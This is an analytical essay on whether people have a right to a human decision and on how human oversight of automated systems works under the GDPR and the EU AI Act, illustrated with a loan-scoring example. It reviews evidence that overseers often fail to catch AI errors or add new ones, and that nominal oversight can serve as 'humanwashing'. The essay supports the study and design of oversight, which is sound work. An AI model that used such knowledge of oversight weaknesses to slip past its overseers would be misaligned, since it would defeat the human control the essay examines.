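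Ana's scoring model is a simple sum, so the bank can show exactly how it arrived at 480 points. In that respect, the score is easier to explain than an officer's hunch. Tasioulas accepts that some systems could give genuine reasons, but argues that they still could not be held accountable for those reasons.

A human decision-maker may also be unable to defend the reasons for a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which was meant to cut the time needed from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft if they agree with it. The ruling then counts as a human decision, but the reasons come from the software, and a referee who has spent five minutes on the file may struggle to defend them.

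### Accountability

The people who built, bought and deployed a system can be responsible for its wrong decisions, even though a machine cannot commit itself to anything or accept blame. Responsibility therefore does not require a person to decide each case, although some people conclude that it does.

Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" but distinguishes the two kinds of responsibility. A manager who adopts a system is responsible in a general way to everyone it affects, whereas a judge is responsible for a particular sentence to the person who must serve it.

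How much this difference matters depends on what the affected person needs. If Ana wants a mistake corrected or a loss compensated, she is better off holding the bank responsible, because it has the money and can change the model. A junior officer might simply be blamed for a system they had no power over. But a defendant may reasonably want the judge who sentences them to years in prison to defend that decision to their face, and no software company can do this for the judge.

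### Discretion

Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Developers fit models to work well on average, so every model is wrong for some people through no fault of their own. The model may be too simple, or its training data may include too few people like them or come from another place or time. It may also lack a relevant fact. Ana's model, for instance, counts three months of income but has no data showing that her clients pay late.

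Cen and Raghavan conclude from this that a decision-maker who may seriously harm someone must not presume that the rule fits that person. The decision-maker must consider how far the rule accounts for the person's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction is and how much harm would follow. More data cannot remove all uncertainty. Their extreme example is locking up a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Even a model that used every fact available at birth could not justify this, because much of what will shape the child has not happened yet.

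A person can claim the right to a human decision without proving that the system made a mistake. If a court chose sentences by flipping a coin, it would wrong even the defendants who happened to get a suitable sentence.

A right to a human decision depends on the further claim that only a person can recognise exceptions, which Cen and Raghavan do not make. They observe that a judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as that a defendant has dependents, whereas most models have fixed inputs. Language models have weakened this contrast since 2022, because they can read, for example, a letter about unpaid invoices. A bank can also program a scoring model to pass uncertain cases to an officer, though the model will miss exceptions that nobody anticipated.

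Huq objects that people often use discretion badly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Other studies found that probation officers predicted reoffending less accurately when they overrode a statistical tool.

Even a fairly good reviewer can create more errors than they correct. Suppose the bank that refuses 10,000 loans, 1,000 of them wrongly, has its officers reconsider every refusal. They reverse 40% of the wrong refusals, which corrects 400 mistakes. They also reverse 5% of the 9,000 correct refusals, which creates 450 new ones. The bank ends up with 1,050 mistakes instead of 1,000, although its officers were eight times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one. If they reversed only 2% of the correct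 refusals, the total would fall to 780.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is a different harm from lending to someone who cannot repay. Tasioulas also points out that departing from a rule is not arbitrary if there is a good reason to depart and the decision-maker reliably acts on that reason. So the dispute is partly about evidence of whether decision-makers do this. In the American asylum system, which assigned cases to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, a gap too large for good reasons to explain.

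### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq also argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors of both kinds on tasks that a person or a machine could perform. One study that Huq cites estimated that decisions led by an algorithm could cut reoffending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%. Handing decisions back to people who make more errors doesn't solve the serious problem of biased errors.

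The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. One conscientious employee found the mistake. Huq replies that if everyone could demand such a review, people with bad claims would use it too, and reviewers could not reliably tell them from people like Taylor. A mistaken reversal can also harm others, such as a needy family that loses its place to someone ineligible. Huq therefore argues that Taylor should ask whether the system that judged her was flawed. Courts likewise accept that even a fair standard of proof will convict some innocent people.

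Huq tentatively suggests that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Such a right would require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards. Huq wants authorities to audit and repair whole systems, and fears that correcting one case at a time will delay that work. Huq also doubts that scattered individuals could use a right to a human decision to limit the power of governments and large companies.

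The proposal would help many people who never complain. But a system can meet its standard and still be wrong about Ana, because accuracy and calibration describe how a model performs across a group. For example, a model is calibrated if about a tenth of the applicants it gives a 10% risk of default do default. That can be true even if the model is using the wrong figures for Ana's debts. The comparison with criminal trials is also incomplete, since courts accept some wrongful convictions only after giving each defendant a hearing and usually a chance to appeal.

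Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than their titles suggest. Tasioulas writes about appeal judges and accepts that AI may be suitable for other decisions. Huq excludes decisions with an ethical component because he thought machines could not make them in 2020 or in the foreseeable future. But that limit is technical, and language models now draft reasoned rulings. If they became better at this than judges, Huq's argument would seem to allow them to replace judges, while Tasioulas would still object.

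Others draw a different lesson from Huq's criticism. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads it as support for a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) finds that the European right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and wants the law to protect human agency by means other than putting a person in the loop.

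### A sentence, a scan and a loan

#### The sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but ruled that such a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Cen and Raghavan criticise the court for relying on the tool's accuracy, which is an average, and for expecting Loomis to correct the information behind the score.

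A judge who passes sentence predicts what the offender will do and decides how much punishment they deserve. Huq defends statistical evidence for predictions but concedes that machines may be unsuitable for assigning blame. The arguments from reasons and accountability are strongest when assigning blame, and a person should do it. According to Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, most jurisdictions hold that AI should not replace judges, at least for now.

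Human discretion makes sentencing inconsistent, but legislatures can reduce the inconsistency by setting ranges. Removing discretion altogether creates other problems. When some American states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes, many juries refused to convict. In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider the individual offender before imposing a death sentence.

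#### The scan

Suppose software misses 5 of every 100 cancers on scans and the hospital's doctor misses 10. The cancer is either there or not, so nobody has to justify the finding morally. If the hospital used the doctor for everyone out of respect for dignity, 5 more of every 100 patients with cancer would go undiagnosed.

*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) treats a right to be diagnosed entirely by physicians as a political right, which lets citizens act on rational concerns about the role of AI in society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts a right to refuse AI diagnosis but rejects this political basis, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion.

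A patient's control over their own body is a simpler basis for a right to a human decision, but it may not cover every use of AI in their care. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in British health care may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. It is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their samples, since professionals normally decide how to run tests.

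Ploug and Holm themselves see three weaknesses in the right to refuse. Patients who use it avoid a biased or inaccurate system without correcting it. They also lose the system's benefits, and as those benefits grow, fewer people will be willing to give them up. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from another AI system. That system must be independent, because two systems trained on the same scans may miss the same tumour.

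The patient in this example has a good claim to refuse the software and accept the extra risk. They have a weaker claim to a doctor who reads the scan as accurately as the software would. Unlike reading the scan, deciding what to do about a tumour depends on how the patient weighs a longer life against the side effects of treatment, so they have good reason to want a doctor who will talk that decision through.

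#### The loan

If Ana asks for a human decision, she will wait longer, and two loan officers may decide the same file differently. Her loan depends mostly on a prediction, and the bank isn't judging whether she deserves punishment.

She has a strong claim that someone should check whether the three-month rule fits a freelancer. An officer or well-designed software could do this by looking at her unpaid invoices. The bank owes her accurate data, a check of this kind and a way to challenge the result. It probably does not owe her a human decision from the start. It would if officers proved much better than the model at assessing freelancers, but then her claim to a human decision would rest on accuracy.

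### Who pays for human judgment

A right to a human decision can turn into a privilege. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the ability of elites to get human attention where most people get automated treatment. Levesque's examples include well-off people having lawyers while others have only software, and online platforms reserving human review for a select few.

Suppose Ana's bank charged 60 euros for a human assessment. Whether this is fair depends on what the money buys. If officers are better than the model at recognising unusual cases, the bank is selling protection against its own model's mistakes, and freelancers with little money will go without it. If officers are no more accurate and some customers just like dealing with a person, the charge is easier to defend. If people are owed a human decision, as in sentencing, nobody should have to pay extra for it.

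The bank could instead spread the cost across all applicants. If one in twenty asked for a person, each applicant would pay three euros. Those who accept the model would then subsidise those who refuse it, which seems reasonable at three euros but less so if a human decision cost thousands, as it might in a hospital.

People who refuse AI may also wait longer for a worse service. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse means something only if patients have a clinically reasonable alternative. In a survey described in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, one respondent wondered what would happen if AI reports on scans became normal and humans became "deskilled or not available". As fewer patients ask for a human reader, doctors could get less practice and become less accurate, giving the next patient less reason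 to ask. A health service that wants to preserve the choice would have to pay doctors to keep reading scans that software could read. Their skills would also be useful for checking the software.

### What people prefer

Experiments on whether people prefer human or machine judgment long seemed to contradict each other. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. The human forecasts had between 15% and 97% more error than the model's, depending on the study. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

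In one experiment in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked participants to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then let them revise the guess after seeing advice. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but only 30% when the same advice was labelled as coming from other people. These participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier study.

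Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants in "AI Aversion or Appreciation?" (2025). People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations in those situations and humans by 0.50 in all others. This fits the three cases fairly well, since reading a scan calls for less personal treatment than sentencing does.

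Patients are reluctant to let software overrule a doctor. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* reports a survey in which 229 patients said whom they would follow if a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis. Two-thirds (66.8%) chose the physician, 2.6% chose the AI, and 24.5% were undecided. The question did not specify that the AI was more accurate, so many patients may have assumed it was not.

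In "Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested how fair people found human and AI judges. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than doubts about whether the judge understood the parties. If so, many people who say they want a human judge mainly want their case decided accurately and thoroughly.

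### What preferences can show about rights

A majority's preference cannot create a moral right by itself. If most patients wanted a doctor of their own ethnicity, a hospital would not owe them one. People may also prefer an option that serves them badly. Huq recounts how in 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, went back to human decisions, and found far fewer.

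Preferences still matter because they show what people experience as a burden, which is a reason to offer a human alternative where it costs little. They also influence which rights become law. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the justifications lawmakers have used for new human rights, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Such support can fade, and Huq suspects that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary.

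People also differ in ways that averages don't show. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, Ploug argues that patients place different values on accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care. The 2.6% who would follow the AI may have as good a claim to their choice as the majority. Ploug and Holm therefore also sketch a right to be offered AI diagnosis.

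The most informative preference would come from people who know the error rates of both the human and the algorithm and are choosing for their own case. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who observed that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. This was not a controlled experiment, but if the offenders understood the risk, they wanted something other than accuracy. Tasioulas takes their preference as a sign that being judged by someone who can answer for the decision has value in itself. Huq would say that the offenders may have a taste for human contact, which is not enough to support a right.

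## What a human overseer must be able to do, and how often it works

Whether or not the bank owes Ana a human decision, the AI Act will require it to have people oversee its scoring model, unless the model is old enough to be exempt. Ana can demand an explanation or contest the refusal only once she knows about the model and suspects a mistake. An overseer can correct a refusal before the bank sends it, or stop a faulty model, which also helps applicants who never complain. But an overseer does not have to answer Ana, so oversight cannot replace her right to object.

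### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The three arrangements named in the 2019 guidelines could all exist at Ana's bank. The loan officer is in the loop, because the officer must confirm each refusal before it goes out. If the bank let the model refuse small loans by itself while a manager watched the results and could halt them, the manager would be on the loop. The head of lending, who decides whether the bank uses this model to score freelancers, is in command.

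*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by what happens if they do nothing. The process cannot produce a decision without a person in the loop, so a loan officer in that role who does nothing holds up every loan. With a person on the loop, the process produces decisions by itself, but the person can prevent, change or override them. If a manager in that role does nothing, every decision goes through.

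On a well-known scale of automation published in 2000, the computer acts at level 5 if a human approves, and at level 6 unless the human objects within a limited time. The scale counts this as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux point out that the human's role has changed in kind, from approving actions to vetoing them.

They also argue that being a required step in a decision is different from overseeing it. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. A bank officer who clicks "approve" on every file without thinking is a required step but not an overseer. A bank that requires no sign-off but has an alert manager who stops bad decisions may protect its customers better.

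The literal test in Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a human took part in the decision, although courts and authorities read it more strictly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so having someone approve its outputs without checking them is not enough.

Ana's loan officer completes each decision and is also supposed to notice when the model is wrong. Baum and Laux do not rule out combining these roles, but they warn that people find it harder to keep a critical distance from a process they are part of. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or an interface that shows officers where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

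An overseer must also be able to act before a decision takes effect in order to protect the person it concerns. A manager who reviews the previous week's refusals every Monday can have the model changed, but by then the letters have already gone out.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would prefer to drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In a remotely controlled robot, signals travel from the sensors to a controller and back to the machine, so a human can join a real loop. A loan decision normally goes out without any signal returning to the system. They would instead ask what the human overseer can see, when the overseer can intervene and whether intervening has any effect, which are better questions to put to a bank than whether it has a human in the loop.

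### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists what a provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions. Ana's loan officer should know, for instance, that the model counts only three months of income.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. The Act stresses this for systems that give recommendations, as the bank's model does.
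- Interpret the output correctly. The officer should know how much more often applicants with 480 points default than applicants with 500.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a credit model, that could mean that applications wait for a person and nobody receives an automatic refusal.

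Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out, and must describe them in the instructions for use.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Ana's bank would break this rule if it gave the task to a trainee who is not allowed to overrule the model. If the bank has reason to believe that the model endangers people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the model and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. In the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, however, banks fulfil the general duty to monitor a system's operation by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

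Article 14 requires human confirmation of individual results only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the list in Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but never its input. The loan officer could understand the model, interpret Ana's 480 points correctly and have full power to override them, yet still believe that she owes 6,000 euros. Article 26(4) requires the bank to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them, but this is not a duty to check each applicant's record.

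Authorities will also find it hard to check whether an overseer has these abilities. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that an authority can see whether a bank appointed and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence that the person could overturn a wrong result. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also cites draft European Commission guidelines under which a high-risk system stays in that category if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output.

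### Four conditions, applied to a loan officer

Article 14 uses "effectively" without defining it. Sterz and colleagues propose a definition based on the aim of reducing risk, with four conditions an overseer must meet. Suppose Ana's loan officer has three minutes for each file, or 160 files in an eight-hour day, and the bank expects officers to agree with the model at least 97% of the time.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Ana's loan officer |
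|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real ability to change the system or its effects | Can override the score, but each override counts against the target |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it | Sees the score and the recommendation, and has no time to look further |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Loses concentration after a hundred similar files |
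| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risks, with due regard for other interests | Wants to treat applicants fairly, but also wants a good appraisal |

The officer falls short on all four, although the bank can truthfully report that a trained employee with an override button looked at every file. The target allows 30 overrides per 1,000 files. If the model is wrong on 50 of those files, even an officer who never makes a mistake has to leave 20 errors in place.

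Some working conditions can both help and hinder oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect people who must justify their decisions to pay more attention. But if officers have to file a report only when they overrule the model, they may accept a score they doubt because they fear they cannot explain their doubt well enough. A bank could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officers agreed with the model.

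Human oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the use. Sterz and colleagues do not set a threshold, so a bank can use their definition to find weaknesses in its oversight but not to certify that the oversight is good enough.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed a broader framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. They treat oversight as a task that an organisation must deliberately assign and often has to divide among several people. They distinguish three layers:

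- Real-time oversight deals with single results, such as Ana's score.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many results and can lead to a redesign. Someone in this role could discover that the three-month income rule disadvantages freelancers.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer could object that the 97% target undermines the authority that Article 26 requires.

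Effective oversight can also mean any of three things, each harder than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that human and system together outperform either alone. A bank whose computers crash only needs people who can take over, but Ana needs someone who can detect an error in a system that appears to be working normally.

Gaube and colleagues explain that to detect errors, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must then be able and authorised to act, and a suitable action must be available. In Ana's case, the officer lacks the relevant information, because nothing on the screen suggests that the debt is out of date. If she repaid it from her account at the same bank, the payment is in the bank's records, and the software could display it next to the debt.

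The framework includes a template for recording who does what, which the researchers tried on four cases. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the work to the other.

### How well people catch a system's errors

Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world, many of which restricted fully automated decisions or required human discretion. Green concluded that the policies assumed, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that research gave little support for this assumption. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that people could provide effective oversight before relying on them to do so.

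The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested the assumption on professionals who hire and lend. In a 2023 study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. These participants solved timed arithmetic problems and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who did well, then showed 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking 12 pairs of applicants each and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

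A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI, this difference disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

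However, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study partly overrode the AI systems to suit their own preferences rather than obeying them blindly. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The AI's influence on individual choices was weak, but it still shifted the results for whole groups. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

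The experiment used simple tasks and small payments, and loan officers might behave differently when a real default could damage their careers. But the participants worked in the relevant professions and knew about the bias, so inexperience or ignorance is unlikely to explain the result. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

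Participants in another study followed biased advice more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) tested how racially biased recommendations affect people who screen résumés, and HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices reflected the bias.

#### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical experiments provide some of the clearest evidence of automation bias, because researchers know the right diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

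| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer simulation study that tested 20 trainee radiologists on written cases, also found that those with more training were much less susceptible. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

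The percentages from the mammogram experiment show how much a specialist's judgment can depend on a suggestion, even when the specialist can check it against the image on the screen. They do not predict how often patients receive a wrong diagnosis, because the suggestions came from the researchers and had an error rate of 12 in 40, which would be unacceptable in a real product. Research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, as it is for Ana's loan officer.

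Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. That model is now old, but the result matters for oversight because a person who rejects correct output adds errors.

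#### More than a hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

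*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when humans outperformed the AI, the combination of the two scored 0.46 higher than the humans alone, but when the AI outperformed humans, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. So if a bank buys a model because it predicts defaults better than the bank's officers do, the officers are likely, on average, to make the results less accurate.

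*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while people who created content with AI tended to gain. The overall loss also disappeared among the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so newer systems might have solved the problem. An update by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that they have not. Across 171 comparisons, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments, so a particular bank could still be an exception.

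These experiments mostly measured average performance on a task. Oversight has other purposes, such as stopping a system that has broken down or refusing to apply an unjust rule, and these may justify a small loss of accuracy. But a company that says it uses overseers to improve accuracy needs evidence that its own staff do so.

### How an overseer can add errors

An overseer can create more errors than they correct, as did the officers who reconsidered every refused loan. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. An overseer checks every case, corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 4% of the 950 right results. That corrects 20 errors and creates 38, so the total rises from 50 to 68.

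This overseer is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one, but right results are 19 times as common. In general, the number of errors after oversight is

E × (1 − c) + R × f

Here E is the number of wrong results, R the number of right ones, c the share of wrong results that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right results that the overseer overturns. Oversight reduces the number of wrong results only if c/f is greater than R/E. In the example, c/f is 10 and R/E is 19, so oversight increases the number of wrong results.

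| Situation | Errors before | Corrected | Created | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| A better system, same overseer | 10 | 4 | 40 | 46 |
| The overseer overturns only 1% of right results | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| The overseer checks only 100 doubtful cases, which contain 30 of the errors | 50 | 12 | 3 | 41 |

The second row shows why oversight gets harder as systems improve. With only ten errors in 1,000 cases, the overseer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one to reduce errors. The overseer in the last row is no more skilled than the one in the first, but reduces errors because nearly a third of the results they see are wrong.

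Oversight is still worthwhile in the first row if each error the overseer corrects does more than 1.9 times as much harm as each error they introduce. A hospital, for instance, may accept many unnecessary follow-up scans to find one missed cancer.

The arithmetic also gives a reason for the bank's target. The overseer in the example overrides 58 results. If the bank allowed only 30 overrides, with the same mix of good and bad ones, they would produce about 10 corrections and 20 new errors, and total errors would fall from 68 to roughly 60. The target limits the damage done by poor officers, but it does not make anyone better at telling a right score from a wrong one, and it prevents good officers from correcting all the errors they find.

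### Who takes the blame

If overseers catch so few errors, companies may have another reason to employ them, which is to take the blame when a system fails. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

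In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

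The operator was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber could have foreseen that a person's attention would lapse in the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove well.

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose help to decide who deserves blame. The researchers hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, and that an overseer is effective if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. A loan officer who lacks the time and information to recognise an error is therefore not fully responsible for missing it, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the three-minute limit.

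In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A bank that gives its officers no real choice may therefore also weaken the sense of responsibility it relies on to keep them careful.

Wilson and colleagues similarly accuse companies of "humanwashing" (by analogy with greenwashing), which means mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe without showing what the human achieves. Green had earlier warned that oversight policies could "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

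The charge of scapegoating is strongest against a bank that adds a human signature to automated decisions to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. It is weaker under the AI Act, because the provider and the deployer still have duties when a person makes the final decision. The Act also requires the bank, not the individual officer, to provide training, authority and support. Whether this prevents scapegoating depends on whether authorities ask for more than the name of an overseer.

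### Changes that can help

People do sometimes catch a system's errors on the job. "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Unlike Ana's loan officer, they had the caller's account and other records to compare with the score.

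**Training.** Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's failures during training became better at detecting them later. For résumé screening, HRD reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. This modest improvement came from a single laboratory experiment, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that training has had inconsistent effects overall. A bank would probably gain more by training officers on its own model's past mistakes than by lecturing them on automation bias in general.

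A score shown in the interface can act as an anchor, so that people notice evidence that fits it and overlook the rest. In experiments, making people form their own view before they saw the AI's answer reduced this effect, although people liked such systems less. Another method gives the person a short list of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the list has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, the person chooses from the list. In some tasks, this made the joint decisions of the person and the system more accurate. The method suits a diagnosis with many possibilities better than a loan decision, which has only two possible outcomes.

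**Workload.** *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes small workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other overseers. Because the workshops were small and explored people's experience, they cannot show how many more errors a better design would catch.

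An officer at Ana's bank could spend eight hours reviewing 20 borderline files for 24 minutes each, instead of 160 files for three minutes each. Ana's score was only 20 points below the threshold, so her file would probably be selected, and the officer would have time to search her account for the repayment. An applicant whose record contained a larger error might score too far below the threshold to be selected, so the bank should also have officers review some files chosen at random.

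A better system can also make overseers careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI examined résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A bank should not use a worse model for this reason, but it could plant some files with known mistakes to keep officers alert without harming applicants. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays.

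**Testing.** Planted files also let the bank measure how many errors its officers correct. If some of the files contain correct results, the bank can measure how many of those the officers overturn and calculate whether oversight reduces the total number of errors. The Parliament Magazine's article argued that the AI Act should require such tests of human oversight. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but does not specify how companies must test it. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend that companies review overrides for bias and tell overseers how their decisions turned out, since participants in their study complained that they never learned whether they had been right. This feedback is difficult to give on refused loans, because the bank cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

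If the officers still create more errors than they correct, the bank could take them off routine files and have them look for faults in the model as a whole. Article 14 would allow this if someone could still override individual results and stop the system. Refusals would then plainly be automated decisions, so the bank would need a legal basis for them under the GDPR, and Ana would have a clear right under Article 22 to contest hers.

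## How much oversight for how much machine autonomy

If the bank takes its officers off routine files, its scoring model will act with more autonomy, even though nobody has changed the model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this level deliberately, independently of the agent's capabilities and environment.

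### Autonomy, capability and possible harm

The bank could change any one of these properties and leave the others alone.

| What the bank changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: refusals go out without an officer's confirmation | The model's accuracy and the size of the loans |
| Capability: a new model predicts defaults more accurately | An officer confirms every refusal, and the loans are the same size |
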